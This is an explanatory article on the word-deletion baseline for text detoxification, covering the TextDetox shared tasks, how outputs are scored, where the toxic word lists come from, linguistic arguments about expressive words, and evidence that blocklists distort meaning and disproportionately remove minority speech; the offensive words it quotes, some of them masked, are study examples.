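# Deleting toxic words to detoxify text: what it does to classifier scores and to meaning

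## What text detoxification asks for and how the deletion baseline works

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but keeps its content and still reads well. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the task page of a research competition, gives the example of changing "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" to "what a bad excuse for a reason". Natural language processing researchers treat the task as a kind of text style transfer, in which a program changes one property of a text, such as its politeness or formality, and leaves the rest alone. The usual motive is moderation. Social networks mostly block abusive messages, whereas a detoxification system could offer the writer a civil version, perhaps while they are still typing.

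Detoxification research began with English. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) published the first study for Russian, *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*. TextDetox, an international research initiative led by Daryna Dementieva of the Technical University of Munich, hosted three shared tasks between 2022 and 2025. Shared tasks are competitions where every team works on the same data and the organisers score the results. The 2022 task covered only Russian. The later two ran at PAN, a long-standing series of shared tasks on text analysis, and covered nine languages in 2024 and fifteen in 2025.

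The simplest detoxification method, called Delete, removes every word in a text that appears on a fixed list of toxic words and changes nothing else. It has served as a baseline, a simple method that a better system should beat, since the 2021 Russian study. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) reused it for comparison, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which tests Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek on Tatar, uses list-based removal as its simplest baseline. Some competitors build deletion into their own systems. Sushko (2024), in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox*, combined it with trained models and came third in that year's automatic ranking.

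Critics of Delete say it gets a text classified as non-toxic but removes or distorts what the writer meant. Defenders say the deleted words are mostly style, so little meaning is lost.

### The three demands

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, give the task a formal definition. A style transfer model is a function that takes a source style, a target style and a source text $d_{src}$, and returns a new text $d_{tg}$. Here the source style is toxic and the target style $s_{tg}$ is non-toxic. The new text has to meet three conditions:

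- its style is the target style, according to a style classifier: $\sigma(d_{tg}) = s_{tg}$;
- its content is close enough to that of the source, according to a similarity function: $\delta(d_{src}, d_{tg}) \geq t_\delta$;
- it is fluent enough, according to a fluency estimator: $\psi(d_{tg}) \geq t_\psi$.

Any two of these requirements are easy to meet if the third does not matter. A program that returns its input unchanged keeps the content and fluency of the original. A program that answers every insult with a pleasant stock sentence is civil and fluent. The 2021 Russian study included a baseline similar to the second program, called Retrieve, which returns the most similar text from a non-toxic collection. Given a sentence that translates as "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads", it returned "We should make this list public. Why keeping silence?", which is not toxic but has a different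 meaning.

The thresholds $t_\delta$ and $t_\psi$ have no fixed values. Under the definition, content must be preserved only as far as the task requires, so someone has to decide what can be lost and how much. For example, the journal version of *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* told annotators that detoxifying a sentence inevitably removes some offensive implications, and that they should not count this as a defect. Much of the disagreement about Delete is about whether a given loss falls under this exception.

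### What the shared tasks mean by toxic

The shared tasks use "toxic" more narrowly than ordinary usage, which covers threats, slurs, sarcasm and plain malice. *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022) reports that the organisers of the 2022 Russian task defined a toxic text as one with "insults or obscene and rude words". The 2024 task covers vulgar or profane wording in messages that may be neutral or hostile, but its organisers meant to leave out hateful texts that directly insult a person or a group.

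PAN draws the same boundary between explicit and implicit toxicity. Explicitly toxic text contains plainly obscene or rude words along with some neutral content worth keeping. Implicit toxicity includes sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group. The task avoids it because, according to the organisers, a message with hostile intent is hard to make non-toxic by rewording.

In practice the boundary is blurred. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, list "idiot" among the five most frequent toxic keywords in the English data. One of their English examples is "You made a mistake you a**", which is surely a direct insult to an individual. Studies also differ in where they draw the line. Annotators for the 2021 journal article marked a sentence as partially toxic if it had no obscene words but was passive-aggressive.

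Still, the narrow definition favours Delete. If the organisers select texts because they contain vulgar words, a program that removes vulgar words addresses the right problem. It would have nothing to delete in a politely worded but contemptuous sentence.

### Deletion step by step

The most detailed description of the algorithm is in the 2021 Russian study. The program works through a sentence as follows.

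1. Split the sentence into tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks.
2. Reduce each token to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "idiots" becomes "idiot". The study used UDPipe, a tool for grammatical analysis, for both of these steps. The descriptions of the later PAN baselines do not mention this one.
3. Look each form up in the toxic lexicon, the list of words to remove.
4. Drop every token that matches.
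5. Join the remaining tokens and return the result.

The program deletes toxic words regardless of context and puts nothing in their place. Dementieva and colleagues compare the method to bleeping rude words on television.

If "damn" is on the list, deletion turns the invented sentence "the damn bus is late again" into "the bus is late again". The annoyance is fainter, but the sentence is still grammatical and still conveys that the bus is late again. Deletion works here because "damn" is grammatically optional.

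Dementieva and colleagues print examples of Delete's English outputs in their study of nine languages. For the input "and nobody gave a sh*t.", Delete returns "and nobody gave a ." The deleted noun was the object of the verb and part of an idiom meaning that nobody cared. Without it, the article "a" has no noun, and a reader has to guess the missing word. Most English speakers would guess correctly, because the remaining words are enough to identify the idiom. Another sentence in the same set, about an issue that is "the burr up their a*s", ends in "the burr up their ." after deletion.

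The Russian outputs from 2021 show that deletion can cause problems even when it leaves no visible gap. Delete turned the sentence about the list of buttheads into the equivalent of "I'm adding you to a list". This is grammatical and contains no rude word, but the reader no longer learns what sort of list it is, and the sentence is arguably more ominous than the original. In another case a parent says, with an obscenity for emphasis, that they would kill a daughter with a stick if she ever dressed like that. Delete removed the obscenity and left a fluent sentence that still contains the threat.

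The program sometimes misses a toxic word. In one input, the Russian word for "idiot" was followed by a full stop and the start of the next sentence, with no space between them. The program left the insult in, presumably because the tokeniser treated the whole string as one word. It also missed a playful distortion of the word for "fool" and a common obscene adjective in a four-word sentence. The objection that deletion destroys meaning doesn't apply to these inputs, since the toxic word is still there.

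Later versions differ in what they cut. The PAN overviews describe removing toxic *substrings*, strings of letters that may sit inside a longer word. Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025), in *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, compared cutting only the matching letters with deleting any word that contains a match. If the list contains "f*ck" and the text has "f*cker", the first rule leaves a stray "er" and the second removes the whole word. On the joint score explained below, cutting only the match did much better in Ukrainian (0.694 against 0.581) and Japanese (0.636 against 0.441), while deleting the whole word did better in Arabic (0.611 against 0.565). Results for "Delete" from different papers may therefore come from slightly different programs.

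### Where the word lists come from

Delete can remove only the words on its list, so its behaviour depends largely on that list. For the 2024 task, the organisers compiled lists from openly available sources and wrote additional ones for Amharic and Arabic. According to TextDetox's dataset page for the lexicon, they also added words for every language from Toxicity-200, a multilingual collection by Facebook Research. The lists vary enormously in size.

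| Language | Entries | Source besides Toxicity-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 141,000 | 2022 Russian shared task |
| Ukrainian | 7,360 | a dictionary of Ukrainian obscene words |
| Chinese | 3,840 | two research projects on sexist and toxic posts |
| English | 3,390 | an earlier detoxification dataset and a public list of swear words |
| Spanish | 1,200 | none |
| Arabic | 430 | the organisers' own list |
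| German | 247 | a public list released by Shutterstock |
| Amharic | 245 | the organisers' own list |
| Hindi | 133 | none |

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) kept these nine and added six: Tatar with 15,600 entries, French with 1,290, Italian with 815, Hebrew with 731, Japanese with 328, and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) with 209. The Tatar list is long partly because the organisers added entries translated from Russian. The fifteen lists total about 177,000 entries, four in five of them Russian.

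Much of the Russian total comes from inflected forms. An English swear word rarely has more than a handful of forms, but a Russian noun changes its ending for six cases in two numbers, adjectives also agree in gender, and verbs have dozens of forms. Russian obscenities also combine freely with prefixes and suffixes, and each resulting word has its own inflected forms. A program that compares strings letter by letter needs an entry for every form. The list for the 2021 study evidently included these forms as separate entries, since the code description, copied at Ecosyste.ms, links to a file whose name ends in "with_unigram_inflections". Lemmatisation would let one entry cover all the inflected forms of a word, but only if the software recognises the word, which is far from certain with slang and misspellings.

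But grammar doesn't explain all of the variation in list length. German and Hindi also inflect their words, yet their lists have only 247 and 133 entries. The organisers used the lists that were openly available, and for some languages there was very little. So although Delete is nominally the same method in all fifteen languages, it is far more thorough in some than in others. Where the list is short, many toxic sentences may keep their full meaning only because Delete left them unchanged.

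### Duplicate, the control

A second baseline, Duplicate, helps to detect such cases. It returns the toxic input unchanged, so its content similarity is 1.0 by definition. Its toxicity result shows how text scores before any detoxification.

Dementieva and colleagues describe Duplicate in the 2021 study as a lower bound on performance. It is also a useful zero point, since a score for Delete means little until one subtracts the score of the same sentences left unchanged. On the 2024 test data, Duplicate's joint score averaged 0.126 across the nine languages. If Delete and Duplicate score nearly the same in a language, Delete's word list probably matched few words there.

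### How the outputs are scored

The shared tasks turn the three demands into three numbers, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

*Style transfer accuracy* (STA) measures how non-toxic the output is. It usually comes from a toxicity classifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a text is toxic, but people or a large language model can judge instead. *Content similarity* (SIM) measures how much of the original meaning the output keeps. The automatic version compares sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. A smaller angle between two vectors means higher similarity. *Fluency* (FL) measures how natural and correct the output is, and its calculation has changed from one edition to the next.

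The *joint score* (J) combines the three. For a test set of $n$ texts, where $x_i$ is a toxic input and $y_i$ the system's output for it,

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x_i, y_i)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(x_i, y_i)$$

In the 2024 edition, FL compares the output with a reference, a non-toxic version of the sentence written by a person. In 2025, all three scores use the reference. J is still the product of the three scores for each text, averaged over the test set.

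Multiplication makes the score strict. Suppose that Delete has handled three sentences, with the following scores. All the numbers are invented.

| What happened to the sentence | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted an optional swear word | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.812 |
| Missed the toxic word, changed nothing | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Deleted a noun and left a hole | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.243 |

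The joint score is the average of the last column, about 0.37. The second sentence has perfect similarity and good fluency, and its three scores average 0.65. Their product is only 0.045 because the output is still toxic, and the other two scores can't make up for that. Poor fluency also lowers the third sentence's product, but by less.

One cannot recover J from a system's average STA, SIM and FL. In the invented example the three column averages are about 0.63, 0.95 and 0.70, and their product is 0.42, well above the true 0.37. The gap arises because J depends on whether the good scores fall on the same sentences. It appears in real results too. For the Amharic human references, Dementieva and colleagues report averages of 0.893, 0.683 and 1.000, whose product is 0.610, and a joint score of 0.601. (The fluency figure is perfect because the measure was comparing the references with themselves.)

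The third invented row also has a SIM of 0.90, although the sentence has lost a noun. Whether a real similarity score would be that high matters a great deal for Delete. The method keeps most of the input's words in their original order, so if an embedding mainly registers that overlap, the output could lose important meaning while its score barely drops. A high J would then be poor evidence that the message had survived. We therefore need to check separately whether the toxicity classifier rates Delete's output as non-toxic and, when it does, how much meaning the output has lost.

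## The case that deletion removes style and keeps the message

Defenders of deletion assume that in many sentences a few words carry the style and the others carry the content, an idea older than the Delete baseline. If so, a program can remove the style words without changing the message.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, built a method on the assumption that deletion can remove style and keep the message. They wanted to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without changing what each review was about. They had no matched pairs of sentences to learn from, only separate collections of positive and negative sentences. But they noticed that sentiment usually depends on a small part of a sentence. In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" is favourable, and the other three words could also appear in a complaint.

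### Finding style words by counting

Li and colleagues found the style words from their frequencies. For each phrase $u$ of up to four words and each style $v$, they computed a salience score:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(u, D_v) + \lambda}{\sum_{v' \neq v} \mathrm{count}(u, D_{v'}) + \lambda}$$

Here $D_v$ is the collection of sentences in style $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the other styles. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, keeps the score finite when a phrase never occurs in the other styles. The program treats any phrase that scores above a threshold as a style marker and deletes it. The threshold was 15 for Yelp reviews and 5.5 for Amazon reviews.

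Some invented counts show how this would work for toxicity. A swear word that occurs 59 times in the toxic collection and twice in the non-toxic one scores 60/3 = 20, so it is deleted at a threshold of 15. "Bus", with 30 toxic and 39 non-toxic occurrences, scores 31/40, or about 0.8, and stays. A misspelt insult that occurs three times, always in toxic texts, scores only 4/1 = 4 and also stays, because three occurrences are weak evidence.

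The score measures association, which isn't quite the same as style. If most mentions of a politician are abusive, the politician's name could pass the threshold too. Delete avoids this mistake when a person has written its word list.

The full method has three steps, and Delete uses only the first, deletion. The full program reduced "great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" to "great food staff and very workers!", next looked for a similar positive sentence, and then had a neural network write a new review from the pieces. A defender can reply that detoxification has less need of the last two steps, because a non-toxic sentence only has to lack toxic words, while a positive review needs positive ones. Li and colleagues similarly assumed that factual image captions contained only content, and deleted nothing from them when turning them into romantic or humorous ones.

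The researchers also checked the assumption against human behaviour. Crowdworkers rewrote the test reviews to flip the sentiment and keep the content. On average, they kept 61% of the words that the program had classed as content in the Yelp reviews and 71% in the Amazon reviews. They changed 72% of the style markers in the Yelp reviews but only 54% in the Amazon ones, so their edits matched the program's classifications only loosely. The researchers then looked at 50 Yelp cases where the workers had departed from the expected pattern. Of the content words that workers had changed, 70% were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience", and workers had paraphrased another 18%. The program had misclassified only the remaining 12%. Of the style markers that workers had kept, 84% did express sentiment, but the workers had reversed it by editing a neighbouring word, as when "don't like"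 became "like".

The division between stylistic and non-stylistic words holds roughly for sentiment. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran, 2019) defines it more strictly. It assumes that a sentence $x$ splits into a non-stylistic part $c$, which has no particular style, and a stylistic part $a$, and that the two together are enough to rebuild $x$ completely. This assumption, known as separability, does not imply that $c$ alone contains everything a reader would want to know.

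Li and colleagues use "content" to mean whatever is independent of the attribute they are changing. By that definition, "the chicken was delicious" and "the chicken was bland" have the same content, but a reviewer who wrote the first is unlikely to agree. Similarly, anyone who counts insults as style has excluded them from content by definition. The defence needs an independent reason to think that deleting toxic words leaves the claim unchanged.

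### What "damn" adds to a sentence

Linguistics offers a reason to think that deleting some toxic words keeps the message. In *The expressive dimension* (2007), Christopher Potts argues that words like "damn" and "bastard", which he calls expressives, have a fundamentally different kind of meaning from descriptive words. Descriptive words help determine what a sentence asserts, while expressives convey how the speaker feels. According to the summary of the theory in *Expressive 'dimension'?* (Cabanes-Calabuig, 2022), one of the six defining properties of expressives is independence, which means that a speaker can change or remove them without affecting the descriptive content.

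"The damn dog is on the couch" is true if the dog is on the couch and false if it isn't, and deleting "damn" doesn't change that. "I stubbed my damn toe" reports the same accident as "I stubbed my toe". *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi* (Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) includes the toxic sentence "shit, I might have it". Without the first word, the speaker is just as unsure whether they have it.

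Grammatical tests can help show whether a word changes a phrase's meaning, which is hard to judge by intuition. *Expressives and identity conditions* (Potts, Alonso-Ovalle and colleagues, 2008) looked at constructions whose two halves have to match in meaning. English speakers can say "rain or no rain", but "rain or no terrible rain" sounds wrong because "terrible" makes the second half mean something different from the first. "Rain or no damn rain" is fine, evidently because adding "damn" doesn't stop the two halves from matching.

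In another of their tests, one speaker claims to have seen the other's dog in the park and puts an obscenity before "dog". The owner answers "No, you didn't", since the dog died last week. The owner is denying the sighting, and nobody would take the reply to endorse the obscenity. With an ordinary adjective, the reply does take in the adjective's meaning. If someone says they saw a shaggy dog and a friend replies "I did too", the friend can't go on to say that theirs had no hair. Potts and colleagues found comparable patterns in Japanese and Hindi, which suggests that the distinction isn't specific to English swearing.

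In the lecture slides *Expressives and the limits of compositionality*, Potts (2013) gives three readings of "Sam bought that damn bike". The speaker may be annoyed that Sam wasted $6,000, thrilled at the prospect of borrowing the bike, or commiserating with someone else who keeps losing races to Sam. "Sam bought that bike" gives no hint of any of these attitudes. The theory therefore supports only the claim that deletion here removes the speaker's attitude and keeps the factual claim. A detoxification system is supposed to remove that attitude when it is contempt, but deletion also removes harmless attitudes such as excitement or fellow feeling.

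### The Russian comparison of 2021

Dementieva and colleagues tested deletion alongside other methods in their 2021 study. They merged two public collections of comments from the Russian sites Odnoklassniki and Pikabu into a dataset of 163,187 texts, of which 31,407 were toxic. They ran every method on 10,000 of the toxic texts.

The researchers compared Delete and the other simple baselines with two families of neural systems. condBERT replaces individual toxic words using BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. It identifies toxic words using weights from a simple classifier, which are closely related to the salience score. detoxGPT rewrites the whole sentence with a Russian GPT-type model. Its best versions were trained on 200 toxic sentences that the researchers had rewritten by hand.

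All the scores were automatic. A classifier trained on the same dataset labeled each output as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers measured content preservation by averaging the word vectors in each text and taking the cosine similarity between the input and output averages. They also computed word overlap, which is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The overall score was the geometric mean of style transfer accuracy, cosine similarity and the inverse of perplexity, which differs from the later joint score.

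| Method | Style transfer accuracy | Cosine similarity | Word overlap | Perplexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 146 | 0.05 |
| Delete | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 264 | 0.10 |
| Retrieve | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 66 | 0.22 |
| condBERT (best version) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 210 | 0.14 |
| detoxGPT (best version) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 37 | 0.23 |

Only Duplicate stayed closer to the input than Delete. Delete only removes words, so its overlap of 0.85 means that a text lost about 15% of its distinct tokens on average, including some punctuation marks. The best detoxGPT kept far fewer of the original words.

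Two results in the same table weaken the case for deletion. The classifier still rated 73% of Delete's outputs as toxic, so some of the high similarity must come from texts that Delete changed too little. Perplexity also rose from 146 to 264, which Dementieva and colleagues attribute to deletion often ruining sentence structure.

Delete's low overall score is weak evidence that it loses the message. Retrieve, which replaces the input with a different sentence altogether, scored more than twice as high and nearly matched the best neural system, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether a message has survived.

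Dementieva and colleagues concluded that deletion can preserve content "quite well", except where the toxic word is essential to understanding the text. The main limitation they named was that no list can contain every rude word and people keep coining new ones. A longer list would catch more of them.

### Practical arguments

Deletion also adds nothing, so every word in the output is the writer's own, in the original order. The neural systems of 2021 could add things the writer never said. The medium-sized detoxGPT rewrote the parent's threat to kill a daughter with a stick as "Granny, don't rush, take your time." It also turned the list of buttheads into a list of people "who contribute to this thread", which replaces an insult with a compliment, while Delete only dropped the insult. Newer models make far fewer such errors, but any system that composes new text can in principle add a claim.

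Deletion also needs no training data, which matters most in languages where nobody has collected pairs of toxic and civil sentences. Mukherjee and colleagues made an English version of Delete by putting a Russian word list through Google Translate, then translated the English list into Hindi. Their classifier labelled 68.6% of Delete's English outputs non-toxic, against 67.4% for a neural model they had trained on 508 sentence pairs. The machine-translated list therefore matched the trained model on one of the three demands, but its outputs were less fluent, with a perplexity of about 600 against the neural model's 221.

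Looking words up in a list also takes almost no computing power, so the program could run on a phone while someone types. By comparison, the largest detoxGPT of 2021 had 760 million parameters, and current language models are much bigger.

Finally, people can see what the program does and correct it. The same sentence always produces the same output. If Delete removes a harmless word, a moderator can find the entry responsible and delete it without retraining a model.

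The choice of word list also gives some control over how much a system deletes. Iglesias, Araque and Iglesias (2023), in *A Toxic Style Transfer Method Based on the Delete–Retrieve–Generate Framework*, tested several lists in an English system that deletes toxic words and then generates a sentence from the remainder. With a 503-entry list derived from the dataset, style transfer accuracy was 0.81 and similarity was 0.83. With Hurtlex, a general list of 1,160 hurtful words, accuracy fell to 0.48 and similarity rose to 0.92. Another setting differed between the two runs, so the list may not explain the whole gap. But the shorter list detoxified more, presumably because it matched the words people in that dataset used.

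### Where style and content come apart

This argument depends on separability, which Potts's theory supports less than it first appears to. In that theory, expressive and descriptive meanings are independent, but Delete removes whole words, and one word can carry both kinds of meaning. LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, a chapter of a semantics textbook, gives the example of "horse" and "nag", which refer to the same animals, though "nag" also expresses a low opinion of them. Replacing "nag" with "horse" removes only the opinion, but deleting the word also removes the reference to the animal.

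Deletion is therefore safe when the toxic word expresses attitude and nothing else, and when the grammar can do without it. Several common kinds of sentence qualify:

- A swear word stands before a noun that already identifies the thing, as in "the damn dog".
- An exclamation comes before or inside a complete sentence. Delete turned "oh shit you just blew their minds" into "oh you just blew their minds".
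- An insult accompanies a name. "That bastard Kresge was promoted" becomes "That Kresge was promoted", which is still a little dismissive but identifies the same man and reports the same promotion.

Swear words before adjectives are a disputed case. Cabanes-Calabuig, drawing on the linguist Bart Geurts, objects that "Kresge is damn brilliant" tells the listener how brilliant Kresge is, so removing "damn" changes the descriptive content. Potts replies that people also say "damn nuclear", although being nuclear is not a matter of degree. On his view, the swear word works like the repetition in "big, big, big dog", adding force without raising the standard for what counts as big. Deletion loses little of the message on either view. If Geurts is right, "Kresge is brilliant" is a weaker claim than the original, but the speaker would still accept it.

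The argument does not extend to "Kresge is a bastard", where the insult is all the speaker says about Kresge. Potts's slides explicitly make no claims about such sentences or about slurs. Even when style can be cleanly separated from the message, deleting toxic words doesn't remove hostility in the message itself, as with the parent's threat, which survived deletion.

Dementieva and colleagues similarly concluded that deleting the obscene words is sometimes enough, but that other texts need non-toxic synonyms and some need to be completely reformulated. They recommended combining all three strategies and choosing between them according to the kind of toxicity in each sentence.

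## The case that deletion censors and distorts

Deleting a toxic word is defensible when the word adds only attitude and the sentence is grammatical without it. In other cases, critics say that deletion both distorts and censors what was said. They add that using a word list censors some groups of speakers far more than others.

### What goes missing

Broken grammar is the easiest damage to spot. Deleting the insult from "You are an idiot" leaves "You are an". Mukherjee and colleagues give a real example, in which Delete shortened "and telling nato to fuck off" to "and telling nato to off". Most readers can supply the missing word, as they can with "nobody gave a".

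When an insult is the whole claim, readers can't recover the claim after the insult is deleted. For the 2024 PAN task, Dementieva and colleagues showed annotators the sentence "As usual you have proven to be an arse hole" next to a version ending in "an unpleasant person". Deletion would leave "As usual you have proven to be an". The reader could tell that an insult was there, but not whether the writer found them unpleasant, stupid or dishonest.

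Deletion can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Removing "idiots" from the invented warning "Only idiots trust this bank" leaves "Only trust this bank", which recommends the bank. A milder case comes from the German data for the same task, in an exclamation that translates roughly as "What a shitty year". The human annotator rewrote this as "What a bad year". Deletion gives "What a year", which could equally describe a wonderful year.

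Sometimes deletion changes the target instead. Removing "shitty" from "Shitty landlords belong in jail" turns a complaint about some landlords into an attack on all of them. Such outputs are worse than "You are an" in one respect, because they are fluent and nothing prompts the reader to look for a missing word. Invented examples can't show how often this happens, only that the algorithm does nothing to prevent it.

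Deleting swear words can also weaken an angry complaint. "I have reported this gas leak six fucking times" becomes "I have reported this gas leak six times". A critic can object that anger is some evidence of urgency, which whoever reads complaints has to judge. A defender would count the deletion as a success, since the swear word carried only expressive meaning. This is the weakest of the objections, because "six times" alone makes the urgency fairly clear.

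The objection is much stronger when the writer is quoting someone else's abuse. Deletion turns "They shouted f\*ggot at us from a car" into "They shouted at us from a car". The writer insulted nobody, but the output has lost the evidence that the incident was homophobic.

Members of a group may also use a slur for themselves without contempt. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) quotes a web page that praises two fictional characters, "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". Automated filters flagged the sentence, but human annotators would have kept it. If Delete removed the listed word "dyke", the first character would become "a blonde baby".

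### Silent cuts and visible masks

Dementieva and colleagues' comparison with television bleeps is inexact because Delete leaves no sign that a word is missing. A viewer hears the bleep, just as a reader sees asterisks over a rude word.

A mask prevents most of the distortions above. "Only \*\*\*\*\*\* trust this bank" is still plainly a warning, and "They shouted \*\*\*\*\*\* at us from a car" shows that the word was bad enough to hide. Masking requires no extra information, since the program has already located the toxic word.

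Readers often recognise a masked word, so "you are an i\*\*\*\*" is still an insult. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of how African American Language appears in the training data of language models, annotators judged whether web texts were appropriate for a model to produce. Many of the texts they judged inappropriate contained respelled swear words or words the writers had already masked with asterisks.

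Masking can also hide too much. The game platform Roblox used to replace blocked chat text with hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of a player who types "There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" to warn a friend, who sees only hash marks. Deleting the two rude words would have left "There's a monster on your!", which is ungrammatical but might still have warned the friend.

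Whether a cut is visible also affects whom readers hold responsible for the result. When a mask makes a sentence hard to follow, the reader can blame the filter. After a silent cut, the reader takes the output for the writer's own words, so the bank's critic appears to have endorsed the bank. The cut therefore both censors and distorts, because it removes the writer's statement and attributes to them one they never made.

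### Which pages a word list removes

The social objection is that some people's ordinary speech contains more listed words than other people's. The best-known evidence comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a huge collection of English web text for training language models. Its makers took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and discarded every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Stranisci and colleagues call it the Shutterstock list, and a list from the same company went into Delete's German lexicon.

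In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the C4 corpus with and without its word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held about 21% of the text, probably because long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers first sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary and inspected the clusters to see what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

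They then counted mentions of identity groups using 22 search patterns. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were more strongly associated with exclusion than words for race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 excluded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The list removed a lot of harmless text, though most of the checked pages were the kind it was meant to catch.

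Finally, they estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4, a corpus of web text. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build such corpora. They argued that whether a word is offensive depends on who says it and in what setting, and that people can be hateful or lewd without using any listed word.

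The model behind the dialect figures classifies a page by its wording and can't identify its author. In *Data Caricatures*, annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were by companies imitating the dialect on social media, and about 12% of the texts overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. So the 42% figure covers pages written in a certain way, and only some of those pages are by Black authors.

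The study also found that C4 had lower proportions of inappropriate and stereotyping texts with the blocklist filter than without it. Even after filtering, though, annotators judged 28.9% of the texts they examined inappropriate and 24.5% stereotype-reinforcing.

Another difference is that the C4 filter discarded a whole page because of one word, while Delete would have removed only the word. The dialect figures suggest whose sentences a list-based program would edit most often, but not how much meaning each edit would remove.

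### Banning words inside a language model

Researchers also used the list to stop language models from producing toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and choosing among them. The word filter set the probability of every listed word to zero, so the model had to continue with something else and, unlike Delete, left no gaps in the text.

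The experiment used 100,000 sentence openings from the web, of which 22,000 were already toxic. GPT-2 continued each one 25 times, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the results. The probability of at least one toxic continuation fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 for toxic openings and from 0.48 to 0.43 for non-toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic text lowered the probability for toxic openings much more, to 0.59.

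This measure is strict, because a single toxic continuation out of 25 counts as a failure. If each continuation were independently and equally likely to be toxic, a fall from 0.88 to 0.81 would mean that this likelihood dropped from about 8% to 6.4%, or by about a fifth. That is still a modest reduction, given that an entire list of swear words and slurs was banned.

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) found a larger effect and a clearer drawback than the earlier test when it added a ban on 403 words from the same list to another detoxification method. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but at one setting perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, which suggests less coherent text. The ban evidently has a larger effect in some systems than in others, but blocking the words a model would otherwise produce can damage a sentence even when it leaves no visible gap.

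### Good scores and uneven losses

Two 2021 studies examined the side effects of detoxifying language models. Neither tested Delete, and their main methods used toxicity classifiers or labelled data instead of word lists. Critics cite them because both found that automatic scores improved while the models became worse at handling text by or about minorities.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 by removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs, and steering it away from toxicity during generation. With all three methods combined, the probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 for non-toxic ones.

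The researchers then asked people to rate 300 continuations for each setting. The raters agreed that detoxification reduced toxicity overall. But after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Mentions of identity groups caused many of these false alarms. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

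Welbl and colleagues also measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The original model's loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised the loss more for the sentences about women than for those about men. It also raised it more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned ones.

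Some of their results favour detoxification. Raters saw little change in whether the outputs were grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the opening. Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of African American English tweets than to continuations of White-aligned ones, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. The researchers also argued that a language model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs because it has no identity of its own. That argument doesn't apply to Delete, because it edits sentences written by people, who do have identities.

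Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with GPT-2 and four detoxification methods. One method raised the model's perplexity 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English but 4.3-fold on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, whose strength they could vary, perplexity on African American English started at about three times the White-aligned figure and reached almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

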